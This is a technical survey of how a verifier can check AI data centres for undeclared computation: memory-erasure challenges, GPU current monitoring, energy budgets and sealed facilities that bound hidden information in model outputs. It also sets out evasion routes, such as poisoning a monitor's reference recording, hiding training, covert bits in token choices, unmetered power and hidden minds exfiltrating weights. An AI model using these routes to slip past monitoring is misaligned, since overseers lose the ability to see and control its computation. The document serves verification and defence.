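Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TrustCheckpoints*, built the first working version on a hobbyist's circuit board with an ARM processor. They used a test based on timing partly because it has no secret key that could leak. Once a key may have leaked, no cryptographic test can show whether the device is still compromised.

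Their system first restores the machine to a saved state. It then runs the polynomial 500 times over 192 KB of fast memory on the processor chip, in a random order. Anything that doesn't fit has to move out to slower memory and back on every pass, and the delays add up. A separate microcontroller sends the challenge and measures the time.

Honest runs took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Doku and Dinda added the smallest possible payload, a single instruction. Moving it to and from main memory added about 4 milliseconds to the run. Using a faster location instead added about 1 millisecond, which is still more than five standard deviations.

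They made 50 runs of each kind and tried three statistical rules for raising an alarm. None of the rules missed the payload. Two never raised a false alarm, and the third raised one in 9 percent of cases in one comparison. With no misses in 50 runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, though the wide gap between the timings suggests it is much lower.

The system has to detect a difference of one part in ten thousand, so the processor's clock must run at a fixed speed, other components must be idle, and somebody must have measured an uncompromised device beforehand.

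A single pass over the board's full 4 GB took about 29 minutes. A payload that used a memory card delayed the pass by 3.6 seconds, more than 200 standard deviations. But one of the two statistical tests gave a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Given such a large delay, this probably means Doku and Dinda made only a few runs. At the same speed, 80 GB would take more than nine hours.

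### Filling an AI server

Checking a sample of the memory is faster than checking all of it. In a proof of secure erasure, the machine fills its memory with incompressible data that the verifier can predict. The verifier then asks for the contents of random positions and sets a deadline for each answer. A machine that has kept something else in its memory will be missing some of the data.

The deadline must be too short for the machine to fetch the data from another machine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) includes such memory challenges as an optional part of a design for monitoring data centres under an agreement between rival states. A server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while reading another server's memory takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, even over a fast data-centre network. With well-tuned software, timing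 varies randomly by at most a few hundred nanoseconds, so a verifier should be able to distinguish local reads from remote ones. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can do this, and most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory.

The deadline must also leave the machine too little time to recompute the data. If the machine generated the fill from a short seed, it could discard the fill, keep the seed and calculate each answer on request. Bursuc and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, prevent this with a network of hashes. Each block is the hash of its own number and several earlier blocks. They choose the connections so that recomputing a missing block takes a long chain of hashes, even for a machine that has kept many of the others. The test is secure if q, the number of hashes the machine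 can compute before the deadline, is less than γ, the minimum number it needs to recover a block.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has tried this method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. On the Pi, the program erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. The rest held the operating system and the erasing program.

The server spent most of its work on hashes that it then discarded because they would be too easy to recompute. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB required about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold, which would have taken 61 hours. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how the team reduced this by dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller network. The estimated time, scaled up to a GB200 compute tray (a newer Nvidia server unit), is 43 minutes.

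Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's 1 TB drive slowed to an average of 160 MiB a second after the first few gigabytes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

These estimates assume a deadline of one millisecond. In that time the server's main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes. Recovering a block takes 65,536, about 1.6 times as many, so the verifier has to know the speed of the prover's hardware fairly well. A millisecond is also about 500 times longer than it takes to read another server's memory, so the verifier can't rely on timing to exclude helpers and has to disconnect the machine from them.

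### An 80 GB accelerator with 1 GB left over

Some memory must always be left unfilled for drivers and the program that answers the questions. samdorey expects this remainder to be less than 1 GiB for a whole GB200 tray, which has about 1.7 TB of working memory. How much this matters for a digital mind depends on what could fit in the remainder.

An accelerator such as an H100 has 80 GB of memory. If 1 GB has to stay free, the verifier sends it 79 GB of random data, which takes about 1.6 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second. She generated the data herself, so the prover has no seed from which to recompute it.

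If the prover has discarded 1 GB of the fill, each query has a 1 in 79 chance of hitting a missing piece. The chance of passing n queries is then (78/79)ⁿ, which falls below one in a million after about 1,100 queries. If the prover has discarded only 1 MB, reaching the same odds takes about 1.1 million queries. At a millisecond per query, the first test takes about one second and the second about 18 minutes. Gligor and Woo's polynomial avoids this weakness because every word affects the answer, but computing it requires reading the whole memory.

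The test does not check the 1 GB that the verifier allowed. At one byte per parameter, that space could hold a model with a billion parameters, several times the size of the GPT-2 model in the DeepProve test. A detailed brain emulation, at 10¹⁴ bytes or more, would need at least 100,000 times as much space. So the test could rule out such an emulation but not a small AI system.

Filling the memory also doesn't slow the chip down. A language model has to read all its weights to produce each token, and an H100 reads about 3 terabytes a second. A model in the remaining 1 GB could so produce up to about 3,000 tokens a second, about 80 times as many as a model that filled the whole memory.

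The verifier could also try to use up the chip's time. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, test ways of doing this when neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles and measures how long it takes to solve them, because the answers tend to arrive late if the GPU is also doing other work. Some puzzles are searches that thousands of cores can share, some are long calculations that have to run in sequence, and some are large matrix multiplications, which occupy the circuits that do more than 90 percent of a language model's arithmetic. A fourth test checks whether data are really in the GPU's own memory.

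Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as rough indicators, not proofs. The verifier accepts the GPU if its average time per round stays below a threshold. This limits the GPU's other work only if the verifier knows the chip's top speed, as with any attempt to keep a prover busy. The puzzles also use a lot of electricity, and a chip that spends all its time on them can't run a permitted mind.

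### Leaving room for a permitted mind

An idle machine is the easiest case. The verifier can fill its memory with random data on Monday and ask for the data back on Friday. Random data can't be compressed, so if the machine returns all of it and had nowhere else to store it, its memory was full all week, not just at the moment of the test.

Even a full memory doesn't show that the machine computed nothing. In 2014 Harry Buhrman and colleagues described catalytic computation, in which a program borrows memory that is already full and later restores its contents. The technique probably adds little in practice, but it means that filling the memory only limits the space available for computation.

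A machine needs its memory to do its permitted task. In theory, the verifier could send it the starting contents in scrambled form, along with an obfuscated program, which the machine can run but nobody can understand. The program would unscramble a small block, carry out one step of the task and scramble the block again. The memory would always look random to the prover, so the prover couldn't compress it to make room for anything else. The scheme's security is only conjectured, and general-purpose obfuscation is far too slow to run a neural network. The scheme would also be bad for a digital mind, because it would hide the mind's thoughts from the operator but let the verifier, who holds the key to the scrambling, read them.

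If both sides can get to the machine, their technicians can more simply install the permitted software together and then guard the machine, without any of this mathematics.

The verifier could also treat the mind itself as part of the fill. Suppose a mind has 70 GB of fixed weights on the 80 GB accelerator. The verifier could query those weights in the same way as random data, but she would need to know the right answers. She could have a copy of the weights, or the prover could open a commitment at the positions she asks about, revealing a small piece of the mind each time. Neither option covers the memory in which the mind is currently thinking, because its contents change all the time and she can't predict them without repeating the mind's computation. If the mind learns, its weights change too.

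The remaining option is to alternate between running the mind and testing the machine. The operator saves the mind, fills the machine with random data, passes the test and loads the mind again. This reveals nothing about the mind, because the verifier sees only her own data. The process takes 43 minutes a day, or 3 percent of the time. The disks would have to be separate from the machine, because filling them takes a day or more.

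After each test, the verifier knows that the machine is clean, but she doesn't know what it does an hour later. Gligor and Woo's test has the same limit, since it runs before the operating system starts and they treat whether to trust whatever loads next as a separate problem. With daily tests, an undeclared program could run for almost a day before it had to be erased. If nothing can leave the machine between tests, daily testing is still useful against a training run that takes months, because the run would lose its progress every day. The unfilled gigabyte weakens this protection, since it could carry roughly 170 million words of text past each test.

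A rule about the treatment of minds is harder to enforce this way. If somebody runs a forbidden copy of a person for 23 hours, the violation has already happened by the next test. Filling the memory then erases the copy and any evidence in memory.

### Every memory at once

The test has to include every device that could hold data for another. If the operator erased one disk and then the next, data could move between them, so samdorey says that the whole system has to be erased at once. This includes devices that people don't usually think of as storage, such as network switches, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to erase those.

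With 100 connected servers, the verifier therefore has to disconnect the group from everything else and test all 100 together. If they pass, she learns that the group held no hidden mind at that moment, except perhaps one small enough to fit in the memory left unfilled. But the test can't detect a 101st server in another building, because the answers would be the same with or without it.

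## Metering electricity to detect undeclared work

A memory test shows the verifier what a machine holds at one moment, but she also needs to know what the machine does between tests. Every computation uses electricity, so a meter on the power cable can help her detect undeclared work. Because she can install the meter outside the machine, she doesn't have to trust the chip or its software.

The current the hardware draws varies over time with the work being done, so a verifier who meters the current can check whether its pattern fits what the prover declared. She can also add up the energy used and estimate how much computation it could have powered.

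### Learning what permitted work looks like

In November 2026, Kimpson tested the pattern-based approach on a single Nvidia H200 GPU (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). A coil clamped around one of the GPU's supply cables took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. During that time the GPU sat idle, ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, trained that model, or did work unrelated to AI.

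The obvious method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work. Kimpson cites two earlier studies whose classifiers recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 percent against some disguises that were missing from the examples.

Kimpson instead used a one-class model to test a check that Scher and Thiergart had described. The model learns only from recordings of permitted work and measures how unusual a stretch of current is compared with them. The verifier therefore needs no examples of cheating and doesn't have to guess what form it will take. The method has five steps.

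1. The verifier records the GPU's current during each kind of permitted work. Here these were idling, reading prompts and generating text.

2. She cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each window with 25 numbers, such as how the variation in current is spread over different frequencies.

3. She fits 500 random decision trees to these windows. Each tree keeps splitting the windows at random values to separate them from one another. A window that is unlike the rest takes only a few splits to separate, so it gets a high score.

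4. She scores a second set of permitted recordings and sets a threshold that 5 percent of their windows exceed.

5. She then monitors the GPU, scoring a new window every second. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

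These figures come from a narrow monitoring test. All 188 episodes used the same disguise, one of the five, and nobody adapted it to the detector. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so the median delay is based on the other 141. The GPU was idle for all but 28.5 minutes of the 8.8 hours. No false alarm occurred in those 28.5 minutes, but with so short a test the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

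An alarm means only that the work did not resemble the declared work. Undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, which suits a rule that a machine may do only what its operator declares. But the model distinguishes only the kind of work, not its content. A forbidden copy of a mind, run on the same software in place of the permitted one, would presumably draw current in much the same pattern.

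Undeclared training is also harder to detect in a mind that learns, because its permitted work includes training. When Kimpson added a modest amount of training to the recordings used to fit the model, the model no longer flagged any full fine-tuning, though it still flagged lighter, low-rank fine-tuning.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The two sets of recordings of permitted workloads form the reference. If the verifier leaves a permitted workload out of both, she soon notices, because the monitor raises false alarms when that workload runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. When idling was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle.

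A threshold that is too high can cause a worse failure, because the monitor misses hidden training silently. The verifier sets the threshold so that nearly all of the second set of recordings falls below it. If that set contains work unlike anything in the first, the threshold rises, and hidden training can fall below it too. In one test, the second set included idling and the first did not. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

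Training could end up in the reference recording through an honest mistake, but an operator can also put it there deliberately by running training during the recording. The model is then fitted to treat training as normal, or, if the training falls in the data used to set the threshold, the threshold goes up. Either way, the monitor raises no alarm, just as if the operator were complying.

The verifier can test a monitor that has raised no alarms by running some training herself. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the one with the idling mistake flagged 0.17 percent. But a monitor whose threshold is slightly too high may catch ordinary training and miss disguised training. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble permitted work as closely as hidden work would.

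Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. A reference recorded during a few minutes of one session flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days.

To witness the recording properly, she has to know that the machine is doing nothing undeclared while she makes it. The meter cannot yet assure her of this, but she might get that assurance by erasing the machine's memory and installing the permitted software together with the prover. The meter could then extend the assurance over the following weeks, which neither measure can do alone.

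### From one GPU to a whole site

Kimpson did not test using one probe for several GPUs, or an operator who runs many different models. The reference has to include every permitted workload, and it is unknown how the effort of recording them grows with their number. At one false alarm per 8.8 GPU-hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The per-GPU rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but it would have to be far lower for inspectors to follow up every alarm.

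A meter at the site's entrance would be simpler than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the power draw of a simulated data centre. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls at that rhythm. The rhythm drifts, and they tracked it with a method borrowed from sonar.

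With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Runs using the most effective of eight hiding strategies escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a whole day. In small-scale training, that strategy also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

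All the power data were simulated, and the hidden run accounted for nine-tenths of the AI workload's peak power. A mind on a single chip has no other GPUs to synchronize with. It would also draw only about 1 kW, or 0.001% of the power of a 100 MW site.

### Energy as a budget

The verifier can also ignore the pattern and treat energy as a budget, much as compute accounting treats chip-hours:

residue = metered energy − energy explained by declared work.

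Suppose a site draws 100 MW on average, and its declared work, including cooling, explains 97 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of a site with 10,000 H100-class accelerators at about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. At that rate, the unexplained 3 MW could power about 3,000 accelerators, enough to run 3,000 minds if each needs one accelerator.

Newer accelerators use more power. According to Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the latest ones draw 1.8 to 2.3 kW each, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 percent. The same 3 MW would power only about 870 to 1,390 of these accelerators, though each can do more work.

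Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole site's electricity use. But the verifier then has to estimate how much energy went to cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each estimate adds error. Metering every accelerator separately would avoid much of this error but could require redesigning the servers.

Even a residue of zero doesn't prove that there was no hidden work, because the explained part is itself an estimate. If the declared work took less energy than the verifier allowed for, the difference could have powered something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much. Suppose the prover declares C operations, which cost between r₁ and r₂ joules each. Let ΔE be the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything besides computing, and q the lowest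 possible cost of a hidden operation. Then

hidden operations ≤ ((r₂ − r₁) × C + ΔE) / q.

These quantities were measured on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The power used for everything else was uncertain by about 41 watts. The hidden operation that used the least energy, in 8-bit arithmetic, used 0.51 picojoules.

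If the declared work uses 42 percent of the GPU's 16-bit peak, or 131 trillion operations a second, an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation amounts to 143 watts. Adding the other 41 watts brings the total to 184 watts. That is enough power for about 360 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each, or 1.16 times the GPU's 16-bit peak.

The figure can exceed 1 because the A100 does 8-bit operations at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining 58 percent of the time, which at double speed again gives 1.16. This is the worst case, because declaring less work would leave the prover less uncertain energy to use, and declaring more would leave it less time.

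The bound is pessimistic, since a real program may not reach all these extremes at once. But Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy, even though one program in each pair contained hidden work amounting to as much as 41 percent of the GPU's capacity. So total energy alone is weak evidence of what a single machine is doing.

If the verifier reruns the declared work and measures the energy it uses, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34. But she also has to know the clock speed at which the prover's chip ran, and no method of learning it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The bound falls to 0.071 if hidden operations use at least as much energy as those of the language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues tested, and to 0.059 with a narrower range for the chip's other power use.

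That is about 6 percent of one machine, under assumptions that may not hold for a mind. A hidden mind might not be a language model, and its operations might use less energy. The calculation also covers only one GPU. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a bound for a whole site, because it would depend on how the operator spreads the declared work over the machines.

More detailed metering also reduces privacy. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, so a fast probe on a mind's chip records something about its thinking, though nobody has shown how much. Researchers have recovered the architecture of AI models from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A monthly energy total would reveal very little about a mind, but it would be much less useful for finding hidden work.

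### How efficient the hidden hardware could be

To turn energy into a cap on computation, the verifier has to multiply it by an efficiency:

operations ≤ energy in joules × operations per joule.

The efficiency figure must be the best anyone could achieve, because hidden hardware may differ from the declared hardware. The estimate of 3,000 accelerators assumed that the hidden machines were no better than H100s.

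Any assumption about the energy needed for one operation goes out of date. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that this energy has fallen by more than twelve orders of magnitude since the 1940s, although progress is slowing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. Sandia News estimates that the energies that limit conventional logic could fall by a factor of about 50 at most.

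With a 200-fold improvement, 3 MW could do the work of roughly 600,000 H100s. To limit hidden capacity to the equivalent of 3,000 H100s, the verifier would have to reduce the residue to 15 kW, or 0.015 percent of the site's power.

For ordinary computing, physics sets a limit to this progress. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. When a machine resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the lost disorder has to reappear somewhere else, usually as heat. The minimum for each bit is

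E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, review experiments that set out to reach this bound.

According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern logic gate dissipates 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum each time it switches, and a single arithmetic operation takes many switches. At that minimum, the 1.1 picojoules an A100 uses for a low-energy 16-bit operation would be enough to erase about 380 million bits.

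If future hardware reached the bound and erased 1,000 bits per operation, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would run on about 3 milliwatts. The 3 MW residue could then power a billion such minds.

Even Landauer's bound does not limit all computation, because it applies only to erasing information. Ordinary arithmetic does erase information. If a computer adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4, the inputs cannot be recovered, since 1 and 3 give the same sum. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts that Landauer thought useful computers could not avoid such erasure, which would mean that every step uses some minimum amount of energy. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) proved that they can avoid it by computing in three stages.

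1. The machine runs the program forward and keeps a record of everything it would otherwise have thrown away.

2. It copies the result into blank memory, which erases nothing.

3. It runs the program backward, using the record to undo each step and clearing the record as it goes.

Only the input and the result remain. This takes about twice as many steps, plus memory for the record. For a program with n steps and s cells of memory, Bennett showed that working in segments cuts the temporary storage to about 2√(ns) cells. A program with a trillion steps and a million cells would need two billion cells instead of a trillion, but the machine would perform each step four times, twice in each direction.

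A real machine also loses energy to effects such as electrical resistance. But Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) argues that in idealised designs the loss per step tends to zero as the machine runs more slowly. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how AI could save energy by running many reversible chips slowly instead of a few fast ones. If the loss per step is proportional to speed, ten machines at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one at full speed and lose a tenth as much energy.

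So Landauer's bound doesn't give the verifier a maximum number of operations per joule to put into her formula. This hardly matters for now, because over the next few years hidden hardware will probably be about as efficient as the hardware on sale. A reversible chip that Vaire Computing tested in August 2025 used only about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

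In the far future, the hidden hardware may be the most efficient, since whoever wants to hide a mind has the strongest reason to build a machine that uses little power. A hidden mind with no deadlines could also run slowly to draw less power. The verifier would have to know the best efficiency achieved anywhere, including in secret. An energy budget too small to run a hidden mind today could be enough to run many later.

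### Power that bypasses the meter

A meter measures only the power flowing through the cable it is attached to, so it misses a machine that runs on its own generator or solar panels. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that monitoring power requires the electricity company's cooperation, and an off-grid site has no electricity company.

Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, describes computers as engines that turn free energy into "waste heat and mathematical work". With present chips, nearly all the electricity becomes heat, whether it came from the grid or a private generator. At a known site, the verifier can therefore look for unmetered power by comparing the heat that leaves with the electricity that enters through the meter.

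Three extra megawatts would warm about 72 litres of cooling water a second by 10°C. If a site gave off that much more heat than its metered electricity could account for, it must have another source of power. This comparison works only at sites the verifier already knows about, and finding others by their heat is a separate task. One hidden accelerator would be much harder to notice than 3,000, because it gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater. A reversible machine would give off less.

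## Sealed data centres whose every output must be explained

A verifier who can't measure exactly what a machine does may still be able to control what comes out of it. She could require the prover to seal its machines behind a single monitored connection and to show that permitted computation accounts for everything they send. An undeclared training run could still take place inside, but the prover would have almost no way to get the results out.

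Several designs from 2026 work like this. Cankaya's system overview describes one, which also includes the memory challenges described earlier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes that system's main component, a Secure Gateway Device for the connection. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar "interlock" and states the principle behind all of these designs, which is that the better a permitted computation predicts the output, the less room the output has for results from undeclared work.

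The overview assumes a covert adversary, meaning a prover who will cheat only if detection is unlikely. Such a prover loses everything if caught once, so the verifier can check random samples and combine several imperfect methods.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose somebody sends a question to a digital mind in a sealed data centre. In Cankaya's design, the following happens.

1. The question arrives over the monitored connection and the answer leaves the same way. A device on the line, called a network tap, receives both as a stream of bytes, mixed with all the other traffic.

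2. The tap computes a hash of each group of bytes. It can't interpret the contents and nobody can reprogram it, which leaves an attacker little to work with.

3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre that also gives the prover a copy. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry hidden information.

4. The prover keeps the readable data. It also writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes stands for, such as an answer or a file download.

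5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to explain them.

6. The prover brings the matching data into a guarded evaluation room in its own building. Computers there check that the data produce the right hashes, run the mind on the question again, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check the exchange against the agreed rules.

7. If everything is in order, the room releases only a minimal result, such as the hashes it checked.

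The hashes are commitments, so the prover can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier wants. The confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If a recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya says that treating every bug as a deliberate violation would quickly destroy an agreement, but leaves negotiators to decide how to tell the two apart.

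Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the evaluation room, so that no computer belonging to the verifier would handle the readable data. Cankaya calls this plan B. One older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, ten A100s would need about a day to produce a thousand sampled proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve is a newer system of the same kind.

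### Doing without a chip both sides trust

Under FlexHEG, rivals would agree on a small processor that both can trust. Cankaya thinks the field should give this approach much lower priority. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In the sealed data centre, each side therefore relies only on its own computers, and the parts that both must trust contain no computing logic.

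The optical splitter is the most important of these parts. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier would supply the tap because she relies on it to report the right hashes. The prover worries that the tap will secretly leak the prover's data, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and checks that the results match the hashes the tap sent.

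The light could still carry a hidden signal, for example in its timing. To remove it, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at times the verifier's tap doesn't control. This equipment could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the tap for comparison.

Traffic leaving the data centre also passes through an active warden, which removes places where the prover could hide a message. Network messages have header fields that may hold almost any value, and the warden overwrites them. Some of the new values must be unpredictable for security reasons, but if one side chose them, it could use them to communicate. So each side commits to a random number, both then reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them with ⊕, the bit-by-bit comparison from the memory test. If the prover chose 0110 and the verifier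 1010, the warden uses 1100. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

The evaluation room has at least three computers, made from different parts and running different software. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and an outside party a third. All the computers receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

A computer simple enough for its owner to trust completely would be too slow to run a large model, but it can pass the heavy computation to an ordinary, untrusted AI accelerator. It sends the accelerator the question but not the recorded answer, so the accelerator can match the answer only by computing it.

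The verifier's computer could still be used to leak information through deliberate disagreements, because each one can give her one bit. Cankaya suggests the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults. Even a few bits can matter, since the computers in this room handle the prover's secrets or a mind's private thoughts. The room may need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

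### How many bits an answer can hide

The answers themselves could also carry hidden information, in their choice of words. Information theory gives a way to limit how much. If the permitted computation assigns a token probability p, the token can carry about

−log₂ p

unexplained bits. A token that the computation predicts with certainty carries none. A token with probability one half carries one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand carries about ten.

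For a record of n tokens, the verifier adds these up:

U = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ.

Each token's probability takes the earlier tokens into account, so the whole record has probability 2⁻ᵁ. The probabilities of all possible records add up to 1, so at most 2ᵁ records can be at least this likely. If the verifier accepts only those, the prover has at most 2ᵁ records to choose from, and its choice can convey at most U bits, whatever code it uses. With U = 10, it could send one of at most 1,024 messages.

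Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so even an honest answer would seem to contain many unexplained bits. To avoid this, the prover has to use random numbers that the verifier's side can reproduce. Recomputing the answer then gives the same tokens, except where small rounding differences change which token is picked.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* as a way for a company to detect theft of its model. They assume that the verification server runs its code faithfully. Rival states would need the evaluation room to provide such a server. For one model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, recomputation limited the information a thief could hide in the outputs to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues round this to 0.1 bits per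 token.

That is still a lot for a large data centre. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, they could send out 40 million unexplained bits a second, enough to carry a terabyte of model weights in less than three days. This assumes the worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the prover controls all the output.

If the verifier could reduce the total to 100 bits a second, the terabyte would take about 2,500 years to get out, but a short message would still get out almost immediately.

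| What leaves | Size | At 100 bits a second | At 40 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | at once |
| A page of text | 3 kilobytes | 4 minutes | under a millisecond |
| A small AI model | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | about 3 minutes |
| A large AI model | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 2.3 days |
| A detailed brain emulation | 100 terabytes | 250,000 years | 7.6 months |

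The bound limits the length of a message, not its importance. An undeclared program could spend a year testing whether a weapon design works and report the answer in one bit.

### Replaying a computation exactly

Most of the 0.1 bits per token comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

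Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences in results caused by GPUs adding many numbers in parallel are hardly ever random, though engineers often treat them as random noise. With the same settings, nearly all the tested models gave results identical to the last bit. To repeat a computation, the verifier needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the GPUs divided the work, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

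The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. In one test on part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched exactly.

If replay is exact, the declared computation gives one output probability 1 and every other output probability 0. A record passes only if it contains that output, so any record that passes has U = 0, and the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on noise.

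The program is slow, but the verifier only has to replay a sample. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests a day would take at least 30 ordinary server processors and would give a 96 percent chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. The chance of catching a single false record among a million would be only 0.3 percent.

Rounding can also provide some evidence about computation whose results never leave the data centre. If the prover adds an undeclared request to a batch, the declared answers may round differently. But some batch sizes give identical results, and some newer software gives the same result for every batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on batch size. Even then, the evidence covers only work that shares a batch with a declared request, and it doesn't reveal what the extra request was.

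The method has been demonstrated only for inference. Training uses additional operations, some of which add numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers of leading models already tend to prefer repeatable alternatives.

Exact replay of a digital mind also requires a copy of its state from before it spoke. If the mind takes up 70 gigabytes and keeps learning, saving it once a day produces about 25 terabytes a year. To check a randomly chosen sentence, the evaluation room would have to rerun an average of half a day of the mind's computation, including its learning. Hourly copies would reduce the average rerun to half an hour but take up about 600 terabytes a year.

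### Blocking results and blocking computation

Cankaya and colleagues write that their tap "does not (directly) prevent covert workloads" but prevents the prover from getting the results out. The tap can discourage covert work indirectly, because a company has little reason to train a model that it can never use outside the facility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, writes in its *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers that the tap makes illicit results much harder to extract and increases confidence that the facility runs only declared work. That confidence depends on the prover wanting the results outside.

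Blocking traffic can sometimes stop the computation too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that succeeded. If these two steps happen at different sites, the attempts have to travel between them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that reducing the hidden capacity of the outputs below 0.01 percent would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The 0.5 percent that Rinberg and colleagues reached is 50 times as high, if both percentages refer to the same total.

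The same reasoning applies to a very large mind. Cankaya's sealed unit could be as small as a few hundred accelerators, so a detailed brain emulation that fills the memory of more than a thousand H100s would have to spread over several units. Its parts would constantly exchange data through the taps, which would make it hard to run undeclared, but a mind that fits on one chip has no need to send anything.

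A sealed connection can therefore be enough to verify compliance with a rule about a mind's effects on the world. Defrauding people or copying itself to another site, for example, would require the mind to send output, which the verifier can check. The same limit on traffic makes the mind harder to steal. Short messages remain a problem, as with the weapon design that needs only one bit.

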